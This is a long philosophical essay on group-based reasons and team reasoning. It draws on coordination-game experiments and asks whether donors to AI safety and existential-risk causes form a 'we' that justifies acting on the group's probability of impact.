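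On this view, other people's unwillingness usually leaves a group-based reason relatively weak but doesn't eliminate it. Woodard's later paper adds that the view correctly identifies what is wrong with a motorist switching sides of the road alone. Doing so endangers people, and the motorist's individual-based reasons already account for that danger.

The view also allows conflicts between the two kinds of reason. Such conflicts are rare under a theory that requires willing partners, because doing one's part usually has the best consequences when enough others are willing.

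### Agency, behavior or power

Woodard's later paper sorts theories of group-based reasons by what they demand of the other members.

| Conception | A person can have a group-based reason only if the others | Can Sereeta have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency-first | would do their parts, with the intentions that make the group an agent | No |
| Behavior-first | would do their parts, whatever their intentions | No |
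| Powers-first | could do their parts | Yes |

Woodard places Gold and Sugden under the agency-first conception, which he thinks demands too much. Suppose Paddy plays Hi-Lo with someone who wants to spoil the result but reasons so badly that he reliably chooses high. Woodard argues that if Paddy would have a group-based reason to choose high with a friendly partner, he has one here too, because this partner behaves the same way.

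Another case counts against both of the stricter conceptions. Paddy and Compo can each cut their carbon emissions by 100 grams, and the environment benefits only if both do. Whenever Paddy cuts 100 grams, Compo emits 100 more. Paddy can make his cut without any sacrifice, but it achieves nothing. Woodard thinks he still has a reason to make it. Readers who don't share that intuition have no need to give up the willingness requirement.

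The requirement might have a second use, excluding silly groups. Without it, a person could ask what she should do as a member of a group made up of herself and every left-handed redhead in the world. The agency-first version excludes this group because the redheads have no intention of acting with her. The behavior-first version may include it, since the redheads will do their parts if those parts are only to brush their teeth. But the behavior-first version guards better against recklessness, because avoiding recklessness requires only that the others will act. Woodard concludes that no single version serves both purposes well.

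Woodard's own powers-first conception excludes plans that are beyond a group's power. If Oxfam's members couldn't end global poverty, none of them has a reason to play a part in ending it. But the conception still allows a great many plans. Two neighbors could mend Woodard's fence, even though they don't care about it at all, and he accepts that this gives him a very weak reason to open the door for them. If reasons are this easy to have, a donor who has one can conclude little from it until she knows how strong it is.

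### How strong the reason is

Alexander Dietz illustrated this problem with a case that Jedenheim Edling (2019) describes in *Dietz on Group-Based Reasons*. A million people are in danger, and two rescuers must each choose A or B. If both choose B, everyone survives. If both choose A, 100 people survive. If they choose differently, everyone dies. The second rescuer is going to choose A, so the first should obviously choose A too and save the 100.

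Suppose that the strength of a group-based reason is a fixed fraction of the good the group could do, say a thousandth. The first rescuer then has a reason of strength 1,000 to choose B and a reason of strength 100 to choose A. If she acts on the stronger reason, everyone dies. With a smaller fraction, the same problem arises once enough people are in danger.

The ten donors could face the same problem. If nine of them have refused to fund the institute, the tenth donor's money would be wasted there, but it would save 2.5 lives if she spent it on bednets. If the institute would have saved 50 lives with everyone's support, her reason to fund it has a strength of a thousandth of that, or 0.05, so she rightly buys bednets. But if it would have saved five million, her reason has a strength of 5,000, which outweighs the 2.5 lives even though her donation would achieve nothing.

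Dietz concluded that a person has a group-based reason to do her part only if the group will then carry out the action. The argument persuaded Woodard, whose 2019 book, *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously*, includes a willingness requirement. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a problem with this requirement. Suppose everyone else will keep their promises, and breaking mine would do more good than keeping it. The best pattern of action that the others will complete is then one in which they keep their promises and I break mine. Group-based reasons would support the same acts as individual-based reasons, so there would be little point in having both. Woodard responds by counting only patterns that are established practices, but he concedes that he has no independent rationale for this restriction.

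Jedenheim Edling finds a different fault in Dietz's principle. In the example, two people can each shoot the same victim, one bullet is enough to kill, and the second person will shoot. If the first person holds fire, the pair will carry out a combination of actions that they have reason to avoid. The principle therefore gives her a reason against holding fire, even though her restraint would contribute nothing to the death.

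Dietz has since suggested keeping group-based reasons but letting any individual-based reason above a certain weight override them, however much good the group could have done. The first rescuer would then save her 100 people. Sereeta could keep her reason to vote Purple, since she has no weighty reason not to. But any choice of threshold looks arbitrary.

### Hikers and commuters

These arguments mostly treat other people's willingness as settled. Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, builds on Woodard's original view but points out that willingness can change. In her first case, Hikers, two walkers in a remote area find a third trapped under a fallen tree that they can lift only together, with nobody else there to help. Her second, Commuters, is based on a 2014 rescue in Perth, Australia. A man gets trapped between a train and the platform, and dozens of people push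 together to tilt the train away from him. Both hikers have to help for the rescue to work, whereas there are more people on the platform than it takes to tilt the train.

If each hiker thinks "I should help if he does", both can stand still without breaking that rule. Schwenkenbecher observes that most people would expect each hiker to offer help straight away and to persuade a reluctant companion. They don't regard his unwillingness as fixed, the way the tree's weight is. She infers that people start from what they could achieve together. She also thinks they should look for evidence of whether others will help, and signal their own readiness.

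This is good advice, but it doesn't show that a hiker should keep straining at the tree after her companion has walked off. She also doesn't have to reason as "we" to follow it, since a hiker who considers only what she herself can do will see that asking for help is her most useful option.

Schwenkenbecher also imagines two people in separate rooms who can't communicate. Each has a red button, and if both press, someone trapped under a log elsewhere goes free. She expects most people to agree that each must press without knowing what the other will do. But pressing requires no sacrifice and can't make things worse, so someone who reasons only as an individual would press too. The institute's donors face a harder choice because money they give to it can't also buy bednets.

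In Commuters, the man can still be saved if one person refuses to help, so nobody has to persuade anyone in particular, and a shout along the platform may be enough. But because there are more potential helpers than needed, each commuter also has an excuse not to push. She may think that her push is unnecessary if enough others push, useless if too few do, and unlikely to make the difference. If they all think this, the man dies. Schwenkenbecher would have her start from the best outcome, in which enough of them push, and take steps toward it, such as encouraging others.

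But her lone reasoner gives up too easily. Suppose there are 40 people on the platform, the train needs 25, and each of the other 39 is 60% likely to push. The chance that exactly 24 of them push, so that one more saves the man, is about 13%, which is ample reason to push. Schwenkenbecher (2024), in *Solving Collective Action Problems*, holds that the two ways of reasoning often agree when a task needs everyone but regularly give different answers when there are more helpers than the task needs, as in voting. How often they differ depends partly on whether people dismiss small chances, because someone who takes them seriously will often push or vote on individual grounds.

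Persuading one person also achieves less in a large group. A hiker can save a life by convincing one man, while a donor who convinces one other donor adds only a little to a large fund. Most of the others are strangers she will never reach, so she may as well treat their unwillingness as fixed.

Schwenkenbecher offers no simple rule for when to stop reasoning as "we". In some cases people should reason this way unless they have reason to expect the others to back out, and in other cases only if they have reason to expect the others to join. The obligations she defends are *pro tanto*, so other considerations can outweigh them. A commuter has such an obligation to push even if she knows that too few others will, but it doesn't follow that she ought, all things considered, to push.

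### Joining what others have started

Cullity (2023) argues in *Participatory Moral Reasons* that when others are doing something worthwhile together, there is a reason to join in on the same terms. If the other visitors to a beach are taking their litter home, someone who leaves hers behind owes them an explanation. If nobody else is, she treats nobody unfairly by leaving hers, though she might still pick it up to set an example. Participatory reasons therefore arise only once a joint action is under way. George has no such reason to refuse his job, because there is no moratorium to join.

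A joint action needs little organization. Each contributor has to intend her act as a contribution to some end, and the group must attain more than any one member does. The contributors can be strangers with different motives who know nothing of one another's intentions. Even people who pay tax only because they fear the penalties may be intentionally contributing to public services.

The asteroid operators may qualify even though a single shot could stop the asteroid. Cullity discusses a similar case in which several people on a boat each throw a life ring to someone who is drowning. Only one ring will save him, but together the throwers make his rescue likely, which none of them does alone.

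Participatory reasons are about fairness, so they don't depend on how much difference one person makes. But if a thousand people have each added a pint of water to a tank for thirsty men and the tank is full, nobody has a reason to add another. The joint action must also be likely enough to achieve its aim, so a hunter has no participatory reason to keep chasing a stag when the rest of the party will probably leave to catch hares. People who have a participatory reason to join are often not required to. Someone who campaigns for disability rights may decline to help look after the local park, because the park's volunteers could all have switched to that campaign without doing anything wrong.

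### What a donor could claim

Woodard's earlier view supports Shivani the most, because it gives her some reason to fund AI safety even if nobody else will, as long as the others could. On his later view, she has a group-based reason only if the others would do their parts. Schwenkenbecher would also have her tell the other donors, where she can, that she is willing to do her part. Cullity would give her a reason to join an effort already under way, but she would have the same kind of reason to join the people who buy bednets, and fairness doesn't determine which group she should choose.

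Having a reason to take part in a plan doesn't make the plan more likely to succeed. Suppose that only one of the five million asteroid operators is willing to fire. On Woodard's earlier view she has a reason to do so, because five million shots would save the Earth more than 99 times in 100. But nobody else will fire, and her shot alone has a one-in-a-million chance of saving it. Suppose she could instead use the time to get 10,000 people into a shelter that would survive the impact. Firing would save 8,000 of the world's eight billion people on average, so the shelter does more good. If she used the 99% figure, she would expect firing to save nearly eight billion people. She would then fire, and the 10,000 would almost certainly die because she was wrong about what the other operators were doing.

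If all the others fire, 99% is a correct forecast for the group, but it isn't the difference that her shot makes. According to Cullity, people need such forecasts to judge whether a joint action is likely enough to succeed to be worth joining. He doesn't say how likely success must be. Donors who together lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 might fail this test if they aim to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, but pass it if they aim only to make one less likely.

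If they pass, Shivani can join them out of fairness while admitting that her own gift lowers the risk by only 1 in 10 billion. If she ignores chances that small and wants to use the group's 1 in 100,000 instead, she needs a principle like Kosonen's Collective Difference-Making, which a reason of fairness doesn't provide.

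## What experiments show about identification and assurance

Experimenters can vary identification by assigning strangers to a group, and assurance by controlling what each member knows about the others. But it is hard to tell from people's choices how they reasoned.

### Why more cooperation proves little

Gold explains why sorting people into groups and seeing whether they cooperate more in a Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor test of team reasoning. People who identify with a group tend to feel warmer towards its other members and to expect more cooperation from them. Either change could lead someone to cooperate while still reasoning as an individual.

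In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 8 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If, after meeting her group, a player cares half as much about her partner's payoff as about her own, mutual cooperation is worth 12 to her and defecting on a cooperator is worth 10. If her partner defects, defecting is worth 9 to her and cooperating is worth 5. She should therefore cooperate if she thinks her partner is more than two-thirds likely to do so. If belonging to the group has also made her that optimistic, she will cooperate without asking "what should we do?"

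Hi-Lo avoids some of this trouble because the players' payoffs are always equal. Goodwill therefore doesn't change which outcomes they prefer, and nobody can doubt what is best for the pair. But people already play Hi-Lo so well that a group identity could hardly improve their choices. In tasks from *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010), 54 of 56 students chose high.

A rival theory also predicts this result. According to *cognitive hierarchy theory*, everyone reasons as an individual but thinks only a few steps ahead. Level-zero players choose at random or take whatever stands out. Level-one players assume that everyone else is at level zero and choose the best reply, level-two players reply to level one, and so on. In practice, Gold reports, nobody has found players above level two. (Strictly, this is the version called level-k theory. In cognitive hierarchy theory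 proper, players reply to a mixture of all the levels below them.)

In Hi-Lo, a level-one player expects the other player to choose at random, and so chooses high. A level-two player expects the other player to choose high, and does the same. Gold and Sugden thought it odd to believe that a rational opponent picks at random, but cognitive hierarchy theory only has to describe what people actually believe.

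In 2008, Colman, Pulford and Rose looked for team reasoning in more complicated games. Sugden objected that cognitive hierarchy theory would predict their subjects' choices as well. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, see some evidence of team reasoning in that experiment and in a 2014 follow-up, but say that many subjects behaved like level-zero or level-one players. They suspect that the games, which gave each player three or four options, were too hard to think through. A better test would use a simpler game in which the two theories predict different choices.

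### Making coordination harder

Bacharach and Guerra ran a small pilot in which they tried to draw players towards the low option. In Gold's illustration of the design, the experimenter calls that option "rose" and tells players that it was the most common choice in earlier sessions. If many people then choose low, the experimenter can test whether a group identity brings them back to high. Gold says the pilot gave modest support to team reasoning.

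Even a large experiment of this kind might not settle the matter. With payoffs of 2 and 1, an individual reasoner should choose high if she thinks her partner is more than one-third likely to do so. If she puts the chance at 30% for a stranger and 40% for a member of her own group, group membership would change her choice only by changing what she expects her partner to do. Experiments using the Prisoner's Dilemma have this problem too, among others.

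Bardsley and colleagues added more options instead. In a typical game, two players each choose one of five options and get nothing unless they match. Matching on any of four options pays 10 each, and matching on the fifth pays 9. The players can't easily use the labels to single out one of the 10s, so if both aim for a 10, they match only a quarter of the time and get 2.5 on average. The pair does best if both choose the 9, because there is only one of it. A level-one player, however, expects the other player to choose at random, so she goes for a 10, which she expects to pay 2 on average, compared with 1.8 for the 9.

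The experiment took place in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with different labels. In Amsterdam, large majorities chose the 9 in games like this. In Nottingham, people chose all the options about equally often, which fits neither theory. Two people who choose this way get just under 2 on average, when they could have had 9.

Between these games, participants also played games whose options differed only in their labels. In Amsterdam, those labels made one option the odd one out, and Bardsley and colleagues suspect that this primed people to notice that the 9 was also the odd one out. If so, people may need a hint before they see what is best for the group. The Nottingham results therefore don't show that the players failed to think as "we". Some of them may have asked what the two of them should do and answered "get a 10", without noticing that they had no way to agree on which 10.

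Donors could make the same mistake. Suppose ten donors who can't communicate are considering five research institutes, and each institute needs money from all ten. Four would save 50 lives each and the fifth would save 45. If the donors choose at random among the better four, the chance that they all pick the same one is 1 in 262,144. They should all choose the fifth institute, but a donor who carefully compares the five on their merits may never consider choosing it.

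The evidence for team reasoning is better in games where the options differ only in their labels. Someone choosing a picture for its own sake would presumably prefer a smiling face to a sad one, but people who have to match each other's choices often settle on a label with uniquely unpleasant associations. Faillo and colleagues think players are looking for a solution that is good "for us" and using uniqueness to find it. Defenders of the hierarchy theories interpret this evidence differently.

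In *Focal Points Revisited* (2017), Bardsley and Ule used games in which the best joint outcome is risky to aim for. The table gives an invented example in which both players always receive the same amount.

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| You choose B | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| You choose C | 0 | 7 | 8 |

Against a player who chooses at random, A gives on average 3.3, B gives 5.3 and C gives 5. A level-one player therefore chooses B, and so does a level-two player who expects her to. Team reasoners choose A. In Bardsley and Ule's experiment, team reasoning was the most common pattern of behaviour. This seems to me the coordination result most relevant to the ten donors in the original example, because they also choose between a joint project that fails if anyone holds back and a safer alternative.

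### When people want different things

Faillo and colleagues studied games in which the players may disagree about which outcome is best. In each game, the players could match on any of three options. Two were mirror images, and the third was always best for the pair. Suppose matching on A pays 10 to you and 8 to me, matching on B pays 8 to you and 10 to me, and matching on C pays us 9 each. If we have no way to single out A or B, team reasoning recommends C. Two level-one players each try for their own 10, so you choose A, I choose B and we get nothing.

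In the experiment, people were more inclined to reason about what was best for the pair when the best outcome also gave the two players more equal payoffs than the alternatives. They were less inclined to do so when each alternative, taken alone, would have been better for both players, as each 10 is in the game with five options.

Theorists have suggested that people identify with a group more readily when they depend strongly on each other, have no reason to double-cross each other and have closely aligned payoffs. All these games met those conditions, but team reasoning explained behaviour in only some of them. Faillo and colleagues conclude that no single theory is likely to explain coordination. They attribute this mainly to differences between games, which evoke different kinds of reasoning, and less to differences between people. The same donor might therefore reason as "we" about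 one gift and as "I" about another.

A mild conflict of interest can be enough to spoil coordination. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had people choose between two options, one of which had a label that stood out. Most pairs matched when both options were equally good for both players. When the players preferred different options, even slightly, they did no better than chance. Isoni and colleagues (2013) presented similar games as bargaining problems. Their players coordinated less often when their interests conflicted, but still did better than chance.

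Donors may agree that humanity should survive but prefer different projects. If they behave like the players in these experiments, those preferences could keep them from settling on a joint plan, even when any of the plans would be far better than none.

### Knowing that the other person knows

These coordination experiments mostly infer team reasoning from people's choices. In *Group membership, team preferences, and expectations*, Guala, Mittone and Ploner (2013) put strangers into minimal groups, whose members have little in common beyond the group itself, and had them play a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two actions. They varied what players knew about each other's membership. Group identity consistently increased cooperation only when both players' membership was common knowledge. When one player knew more than the other about their membership, the effect was inconsistent.

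This supports Hindriks's claim that trust comes from common knowledge of membership. It also fits the theory of bounded generalized reciprocity, in which people help members of their own group because they expect someone in the group, though not necessarily the person they helped, to return the favour. Someone who knows that her partner is unaware of their shared membership has little reason to expect him to favour her.

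The result also fits Sugden's theory, which requires assurance, but Bacharach's theory can explain it too. When cooperating alone would hurt the pair, Bacharach's team reasoner cooperates only if she thinks her partner is likely enough to identify with the pair. If her partner doesn't know that they belong to the same group, she may well think this too unlikely and defect. To test between the theories, experimenters need a game in which one cooperator is better for the pair than none, such as Pacuit and Roy's example of two people deciding how hard to work. In that game, Bacharach's team reasoner would work hard even if her partner didn't know they belonged to the same group, while Sugden's would not.

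Sugden's theory also requires much more than common knowledge of membership. Two players may both know that they belong to the same group without knowing whether the other thinks of it as a single agent or endorses team reasoning. People may treat membership as evidence of these things, or they may cooperate for some other reason.

Other evidence counts against the idea that expectations explain in-group favouritism. In *The rationale of in-group favoritism*, Ciccarone, Di Bartolomeo and Papa tested whether people favour their own group because they like its members or because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone who expects help. They found that changes in expectations could not account for the favouritism, and concluded that a preference for group members is the most powerful explanation. This need not contradict Guala and colleagues, because knowing that someone else recognises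 you as a fellow member could increase your goodwill towards them without changing what you expect them to do.

It is also unclear how far findings about minimal groups apply to groups that people care about. Social identity theory, the main alternative to bounded reciprocity, explains loyalty to a group by its place in a person's sense of who they are. Nakagawa, Yokota and Nakanishi (2015) tested both theories on 117 students who were baseball fans. They note that most earlier research on real groups supported social identity theory and that evidence for bounded reciprocity was limited. A lifelong fan may help another fan who doesn't know that they support the same team. If donors resemble fans, mutual knowledge may matter less to them than it did to Guala's players.

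### A simulated population

Almost all of these experiments involve two people at a time. Noichl and Marx, at the University of Bamberg, modelled a larger population, but in a computer simulation with no human participants. Their 100 agents are placed on a grid and repeatedly play Hi-Lo, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt with their immediate neighbours. In the Stag Hunt, a player can take a modest payoff alone or try for a larger one, which they get only if the other player tries for it too.

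Clusters of cooperating team reasoners form on the grid. Neighbours in a cluster keep confirming one another's belief that cooperation is worthwhile, and the cluster can survive when individual agents drop out. The simulation therefore illustrates how confidence could persist in a small part of a population without everyone being sure of everyone else. But Noichl and Marx set the number of team reasoners in advance, so their results can't show how many people identify with a group or why.

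### From the laboratory to scattered donors

The coordination experiments show that strangers can often settle on a joint plan without talking, making promises or having any shared history. This is partly because the experimenter gives them all the same short list of options and payoffs. Donors have to estimate the payoffs themselves, so even those who identify strongly with one another may fail to support the same institute because they disagree about how many lives it would save.

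The success rates don't carry over either, especially to large groups. Suppose that donors do their part in a joint plan at the rate seen in the Hi-Lo tasks, 54 out of 56, and that they decide independently. A project that needs ten donors would get all of them about 70% of the time, and one that needs a hundred would succeed less than 3% of the time. People may also become less willing to cooperate as a group grows. In experiments with repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas that kept the main payoffs the same, cooperation fell as the number of players rose, up to nine. The experimenters attributed this to players' greater uncertainty about what the others would do.

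Donors may not form a group in the sense that matters. Kiyonari and Yamagishi, in *Ingroup cooperation and the social exchange heuristic*, draw on a sociological tradition in which people who share a feature, such as sitting in the same airport waiting area, become a group only through actual or imaginary interactions. Experimenters can supply the interaction by having people play a game together, but a label alone may not be enough to make them identify with the group. One of the three methods that Guala and colleagues used to create a group identity failed. Donors who chose their cause and have supported it for years might identify with one another much more strongly than participants who have just joined a group in an experiment, or they might never think of one another.

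Donors also differ in what they know about one another. Someone who reads about other people's gifts but gives anonymously knows that they belong to her community, but they don't know that she does. This resembles the case where Guala and colleagues found no systematic effect of group membership. An experimenter can fix this by telling both players about their membership. Thousands of donors in different countries get no such announcement, although a public list of donors could partly substitute for one.

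Much of the evidence on group identity also concerns a different kind of cooperation from pooling donations. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014) points out that research has concentrated on altruism, in which one person gives something up to benefit another, and has paid less attention to coordination that benefits everyone involved. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up money she could have kept. The institute's donors have already decided to give their money away, so laboratory subjects' reluctance to make sacrifices is little evidence of whether the donors would pool it.

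None of these games tests whether identifying with a group changes how people treat tiny probabilities, because the players' choices fully determine the payoffs. An experiment could test this by offering each of a thousand people a cheap ticket with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of winning. If at least one ticket wins, a charity receives a single large donation. Any one person's ticket will almost certainly lose, but if everyone buys one, the charity has about a 63% chance of receiving the donation.

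This design would also avoid the main problems with the Prisoner's Dilemma. The money goes to the charity, so warmer feelings towards the other participants don't give anyone a reason to buy a ticket. An individual reasoner who expects the others to buy tickets has less reason to buy one, because somebody else is then more likely to win. If people bought more tickets after coming to see themselves as a group, neither goodwill nor optimism about the others would easily explain the increase.

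## Whether the existential risk community is a "we"

Experimenters decide who belongs to a group before anyone makes a choice, but Shivani has to decide for herself whom she means by "we". She could mean the staff of a project she supports, AI safety researchers, everyone who gives money to reduce existential risk, or all of humanity. If she ignores small probabilities, her choice of group may determine whether a gift to AI safety is worth making.

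### Picking a group for its chance

The table scales up Kosonen's figure for Shivani's gift in proportion to the amount of money and compares the results with Condorcet's threshold (1 in 144,768) and Buffon's (1 in 10,000).

| Who "we" are | Money | Reduction in risk | Above Condorcet's threshold? | Above Buffon's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shivani | $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | No | No |
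| Shivani and nine friends | $100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | No | No |
| A large circle of donors | $100 million | 1 in 1 million | No | No |
| A whole field's donors | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | Yes | No |
| Donors and some governments | $20 billion | 1 in 5,000 | Yes | Yes |

Suppose Shivani uses Condorcet's threshold and would like to support AI safety. She can work down the table until she finds a group with enough money, about $690 million, and declare herself a member. Her argument is then circular, because she says the group's chance should guide her as a member, but she counted herself as a member because that chance was large enough. Someone who preferred to buy bednets could stop at the nine friends with equal justification.

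The same trick works for much less promising causes. Kosonen puts the reduction in extinction risk from spending $10,000 at 1 in 50 trillion for pandemic prevention and 1 in 33,000 trillion for asteroid detection. To pass Condorcet's threshold for pandemics, Shivani would need a group with about $3.5 trillion, which she could get by counting a few large governments as "us". For asteroids she would need $2.3 quadrillion, which is more than all the wealth in the world, so she would have to include people from other centuries.

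Susan Hurley proposes that people should choose the unit of agency that best realizes their goals. Shivani can't draw the group's boundary this way, because to compare the units she must first decide whether to use her own chance or the group's. If she uses her own, joining any of these groups adds 1 in 10 billion, which she ignores, so no group is better than another. If she uses the group's, she is already reasoning as a member. She therefore needs some other ground for drawing the boundary, and has to draw it before she looks at the probabilities.

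### How wide to draw the line

One such ground is Kosonen's suggestion of counting those who share a collective endeavor with oneself. Another comes from evidential decision theory, on which people count in proportion to their relevant similarity to Shivani. A retired engineer who has never heard of her but weighs up gifts exactly as she does would count for much more than a friend who gives to the same fund on a whim.

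She faces a trade-off wherever she draws the line. A narrow "we" leaves her open to Each-We Dilemmas with outsiders, and Kosonen points out that the outsiders may include future generations. Suppose each generation can maintain a seed vault that has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being essential to humanity's survival in its time. A generation that uses Condorcet's threshold will let the vault decay. If ten thousand generations in a row do this, there is about a 5% chance that one of them dies out for lack of seeds. All the generations would do better to think of themselves as one group, but people alive now share no project, in any ordinary sense, with people born 200,000 years later.

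A wide "we" conflicts with *Separability*, which is roughly the principle that a person's ranking of the options in her own part of the world should not depend on what is happening far away. An asteroid operator who follows Kosonen's Collective Difference-Making violates this principle. She should fire if enough other people have such a choice, but not if she is the only one, even though her own weapon and its cost are the same in both cases.

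Kosonen also describes a case in which the size of the group depends on the decision it is supposed to guide. An agent thinks there is a tiny probability that countless others face choices like hers. Either policy towards small probabilities then justifies itself, because if she ignores this one, her group is small and she was right to ignore it, while if she takes it seriously, her group is enormous and she was right to do so.

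Bacharach's theory avoids some of this, because a plan for the team covers only people who identify with the group. Distant strangers who have never thought of Shivani as one of "us" are not part of her team, however many of them there are. But this means she may still end up in a dilemma with all of them.

### Combinations, coalitions and collectives

Stephanie Collins's *Precis of Group Duties* classifies groups by how their members are connected. A *collective* has a group decision-making procedure that can take moral considerations into account. A *coalition* has no such procedure, but its members share a goal, have common knowledge that they share it, and are disposed to work together toward it. Any other collection of agents is a *combination*. A university is a collective, liberals are a coalition and humankind is a combination. Collins (2019) also counts environmentalists as a coalition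 and the affluent as a combination.

The people who work on existential risk look most like the environmentalists. They have no common decision procedure, but researchers who read one another's papers and meet at the same conferences plausibly know that they share a goal, and many are ready to help one another. A donor who gives anonymously and tells nobody is harder to place, because she has the goal but the others don't know that she does. An engineer who tests AI systems for dangerous behavior only because the pay is good may not have the goal. So the community is probably a coalition near its center and a combination toward its edges.

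In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, Schwenkenbecher objects that three categories don't always fit a messy social reality, and suggests starting from what the people involved know. That seems sensible here, because one conversation could make the anonymous donor part of the coalition.

Collins thinks a group's category affects how its members should reason. Members of a combination should do the best they can given what they expect from the others, while members of a coalition should presume that the others will do their part. She believes this presumption is the only essential part of what other philosophers call we-reasoning, and she calls reasoning that relies on it alone "coalition-reasoning".

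A Hi-Lo player has enough reason to choose high if she presumes that her partner will. A similar presumption gives no reason to fire to an asteroid operator who ignores small probabilities, because she sees no benefit in her own shot even if all the others fire. So even if donors to AI safety are a coalition, coalition-reasoning doesn't allow Shivani to use the group's chance in place of her own. To do that, she has to evaluate the whole plan as a member of the group.

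Collins also denies that combinations and coalitions can have moral duties, because they can't make decisions. When people say that humankind must end the fossil fuel industry, the most that can be true is that individuals have duties to act in response to one another, or to form a collective that can end it. On her account, a collective can last a few minutes and make its decisions by conversation, so ten donors around a kitchen table could quickly become one.

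*Collectivities without Intention* defends a much more inclusive view, on which people form a collectivity if they depend on one another to achieve a shared purpose or satisfy a fundamental interest, whether or not they acknowledge this. All of humanity might qualify, because nobody can secure its survival alone. But a person can depend on others without thinking of them as part of an "us", and she can't engage in team reasoning until she does.

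### Who is supposed to act?

Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What ‘We’?*, is suspicious of the word itself. One of her examples is a lecture by the environmental writer George Monbiot, who complains that "we" can't be bothered to mobilize. She asks who is supposed to do the mobilizing. If Monbiot means that every individual must act whatever the rest do, his claim is often false. Suppose three friends find a broken-down car that only three people can push, and two of them dislike the driver and refuse to help. Lawford-Smith thinks it can't be the third friend's duty to go and push the car by herself. (On Woodard's earlier view, she would still have some reason to.)

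Lawford-Smith allows two exceptions. The first is when success requires everyone to cooperate, as when a supermarket will give up plastic bags only if no customer complains. The second is when every contribution adds something. When the Against Malaria Foundation asks the world for a large sum, it is in effect asking each person to give, because each gift buys more bednets.

Shivani's gift fits the bednet pattern if returns are proportional. "We should fund AI safety" is then shorthand for "each of us should", and a donor who maximizes expected value can act on it without asking who "we" are. The shorthand fails for a donor who ignores small probabilities, because she sees no benefit in any single gift. It also fails when the work requires people to do different things. A field may need a few more engineers, one good lawyer and no more writers of introductory essays, and a new graduate can't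 work out from "we should make AI safe" which of these to become.

Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if someone sets common goals and a procedure for assigning roles, at least two people intend to let these influence their own decisions, and someone then assigns the roles. Members don't have to obey every time. Even so, humanity and "the global community" clearly fail this test, and so does the existential risk community, because nobody in it has the job of telling everyone else what to do.

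The hardest cases for Lawford-Smith are groups that act well without organization. She imagines prisoners in forced-labor camps who would all die for freedom but can't communicate. One act of defiance could set off an uprising because each prisoner already knows how to respond. Similarly, a student who sees others painting signs for a protest may start attaching the signs to sticks without being asked. Lawford-Smith calls such people *responsive*, a property she attributes to the individuals, not to the group. Responsiveness works when everyone shares an end and the roles are obvious. For problems like climate change, where the roles aren't obvious, she thinks building organized groups is the somewhat more reliable solution.

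Lawford-Smith's argument is about obligations, so it doesn't rule out team reasoning among people who have no organization. But each person has to be able to work out their own part, and the less obvious the parts are, the more a scattered group needs the kind of structure she describes.

### What surveys of the community measure

Whether the members of this community identify with it is partly an empirical question. The best-known source of data is the EA Survey, a survey of effective altruists. It leaves out people who work on AI safety but aren't effective altruists, and it includes many effective altruists who work on other causes.

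In *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, Sleegers and Moss (2024) invited responses from anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or had engaged with its community, however loosely. People who felt no connection with the movement had little reason to respond, so the sample can't show what proportion of those working on existential risk feel connected to it.

According to an organizer's comment on *Announcing EA Survey 2022*, the survey had separate questions until 2018 on whether respondents could be described as "an effective altruist" and whether they subscribed to the movement's basic ideas. After that, only a scale of self-reported engagement remained. Rethink Priorities, the research organization behind the survey, describes highly engaged people on the 2019 scale as heavily involved in the community, perhaps by leading a local group or working at an aligned organization, and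 as making "heavy use" of the principles of effective altruism in decisions about careers or donations.

Shivani could truthfully choose that description and still reason entirely as an individual. She might, for example, look for the gift that does the most good with *her* $10,000. Rethink Priorities calls the scale an imperfect proxy that may miss commitment and dedication. It also notes that people who live near London or San Francisco, where the movement holds more of its conferences, can more easily reach the higher levels. A donor in a small town who has read widely about the movement and thinks of its members as "us" could score below someone who attends the conferences to socialize.

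*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) analyzes about 1,850 responses. One question comes closer to treating the community as an agent, because it asks what percentage of "EA's resources" should go to each broad type of cause. To answer, respondents have to imagine one budget and a best way to divide it. Taxpayers do the same when they say how much the government should spend on roads, and they can do so without seeing the government's choices as their own. In Gold's terms, the question may detect entification, but it doesn't show that respondents see themselves as part of the agent.

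Respondents also tended to agree that they had learned a lot from effective altruists with different priorities. This suggests goodwill and a habit of listening, but not necessarily group identification, since rival chess players also learn from each other.

Two other questions bear on whether members need a "we" at all. Pedersen and Moss report that respondents, on average, agreed somewhat that they were comfortable supporting low-probability, high-impact interventions, but were neutral about being roughly risk-neutral if that made it more likely that they would have "no impact at all". The wording concerns each respondent's own impact. Respondents were not asked whether they would feel differently about a low personal chance if the group's chance were high, and the group's chance is what matters to a team reasoner.

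These surveys record labels, beliefs, activities and opinions about priorities, but none of them measures group identification in Gold and Sugden's sense. Researchers could measure it better by describing a choice in which the two kinds of reasoning can lead to different decisions, such as the ten donors' choice between the institute and bednets, and asking respondents what they would consider first. They would still need to check the answers against what respondents do.

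### One objective or several

Surveys are more informative about whether the community has a single objective, and effective altruists as a whole don't seem to have one. Pedersen and Moss report that 35% of respondents consider AI risks a top priority, and 30% say the same of global health and poverty. On average, respondents would give about 37% of the movement's resources to causes that help people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes, which include preventing global catastrophes, and 24% to animals.

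The most committed members are not much more united. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarizes the same data and reports that engagement predicts priorities far better than demographics do. But even highly engaged respondents would give longtermist causes only 38.9% of the resources. Respondents divide into two camps on whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* likewise describes its effective altruist respondents as lukewarm about making longtermist causes the movement's primary focus. If effective altruists are the "we", they do not agree on whether Shivani should buy bednets or fund AI safety.

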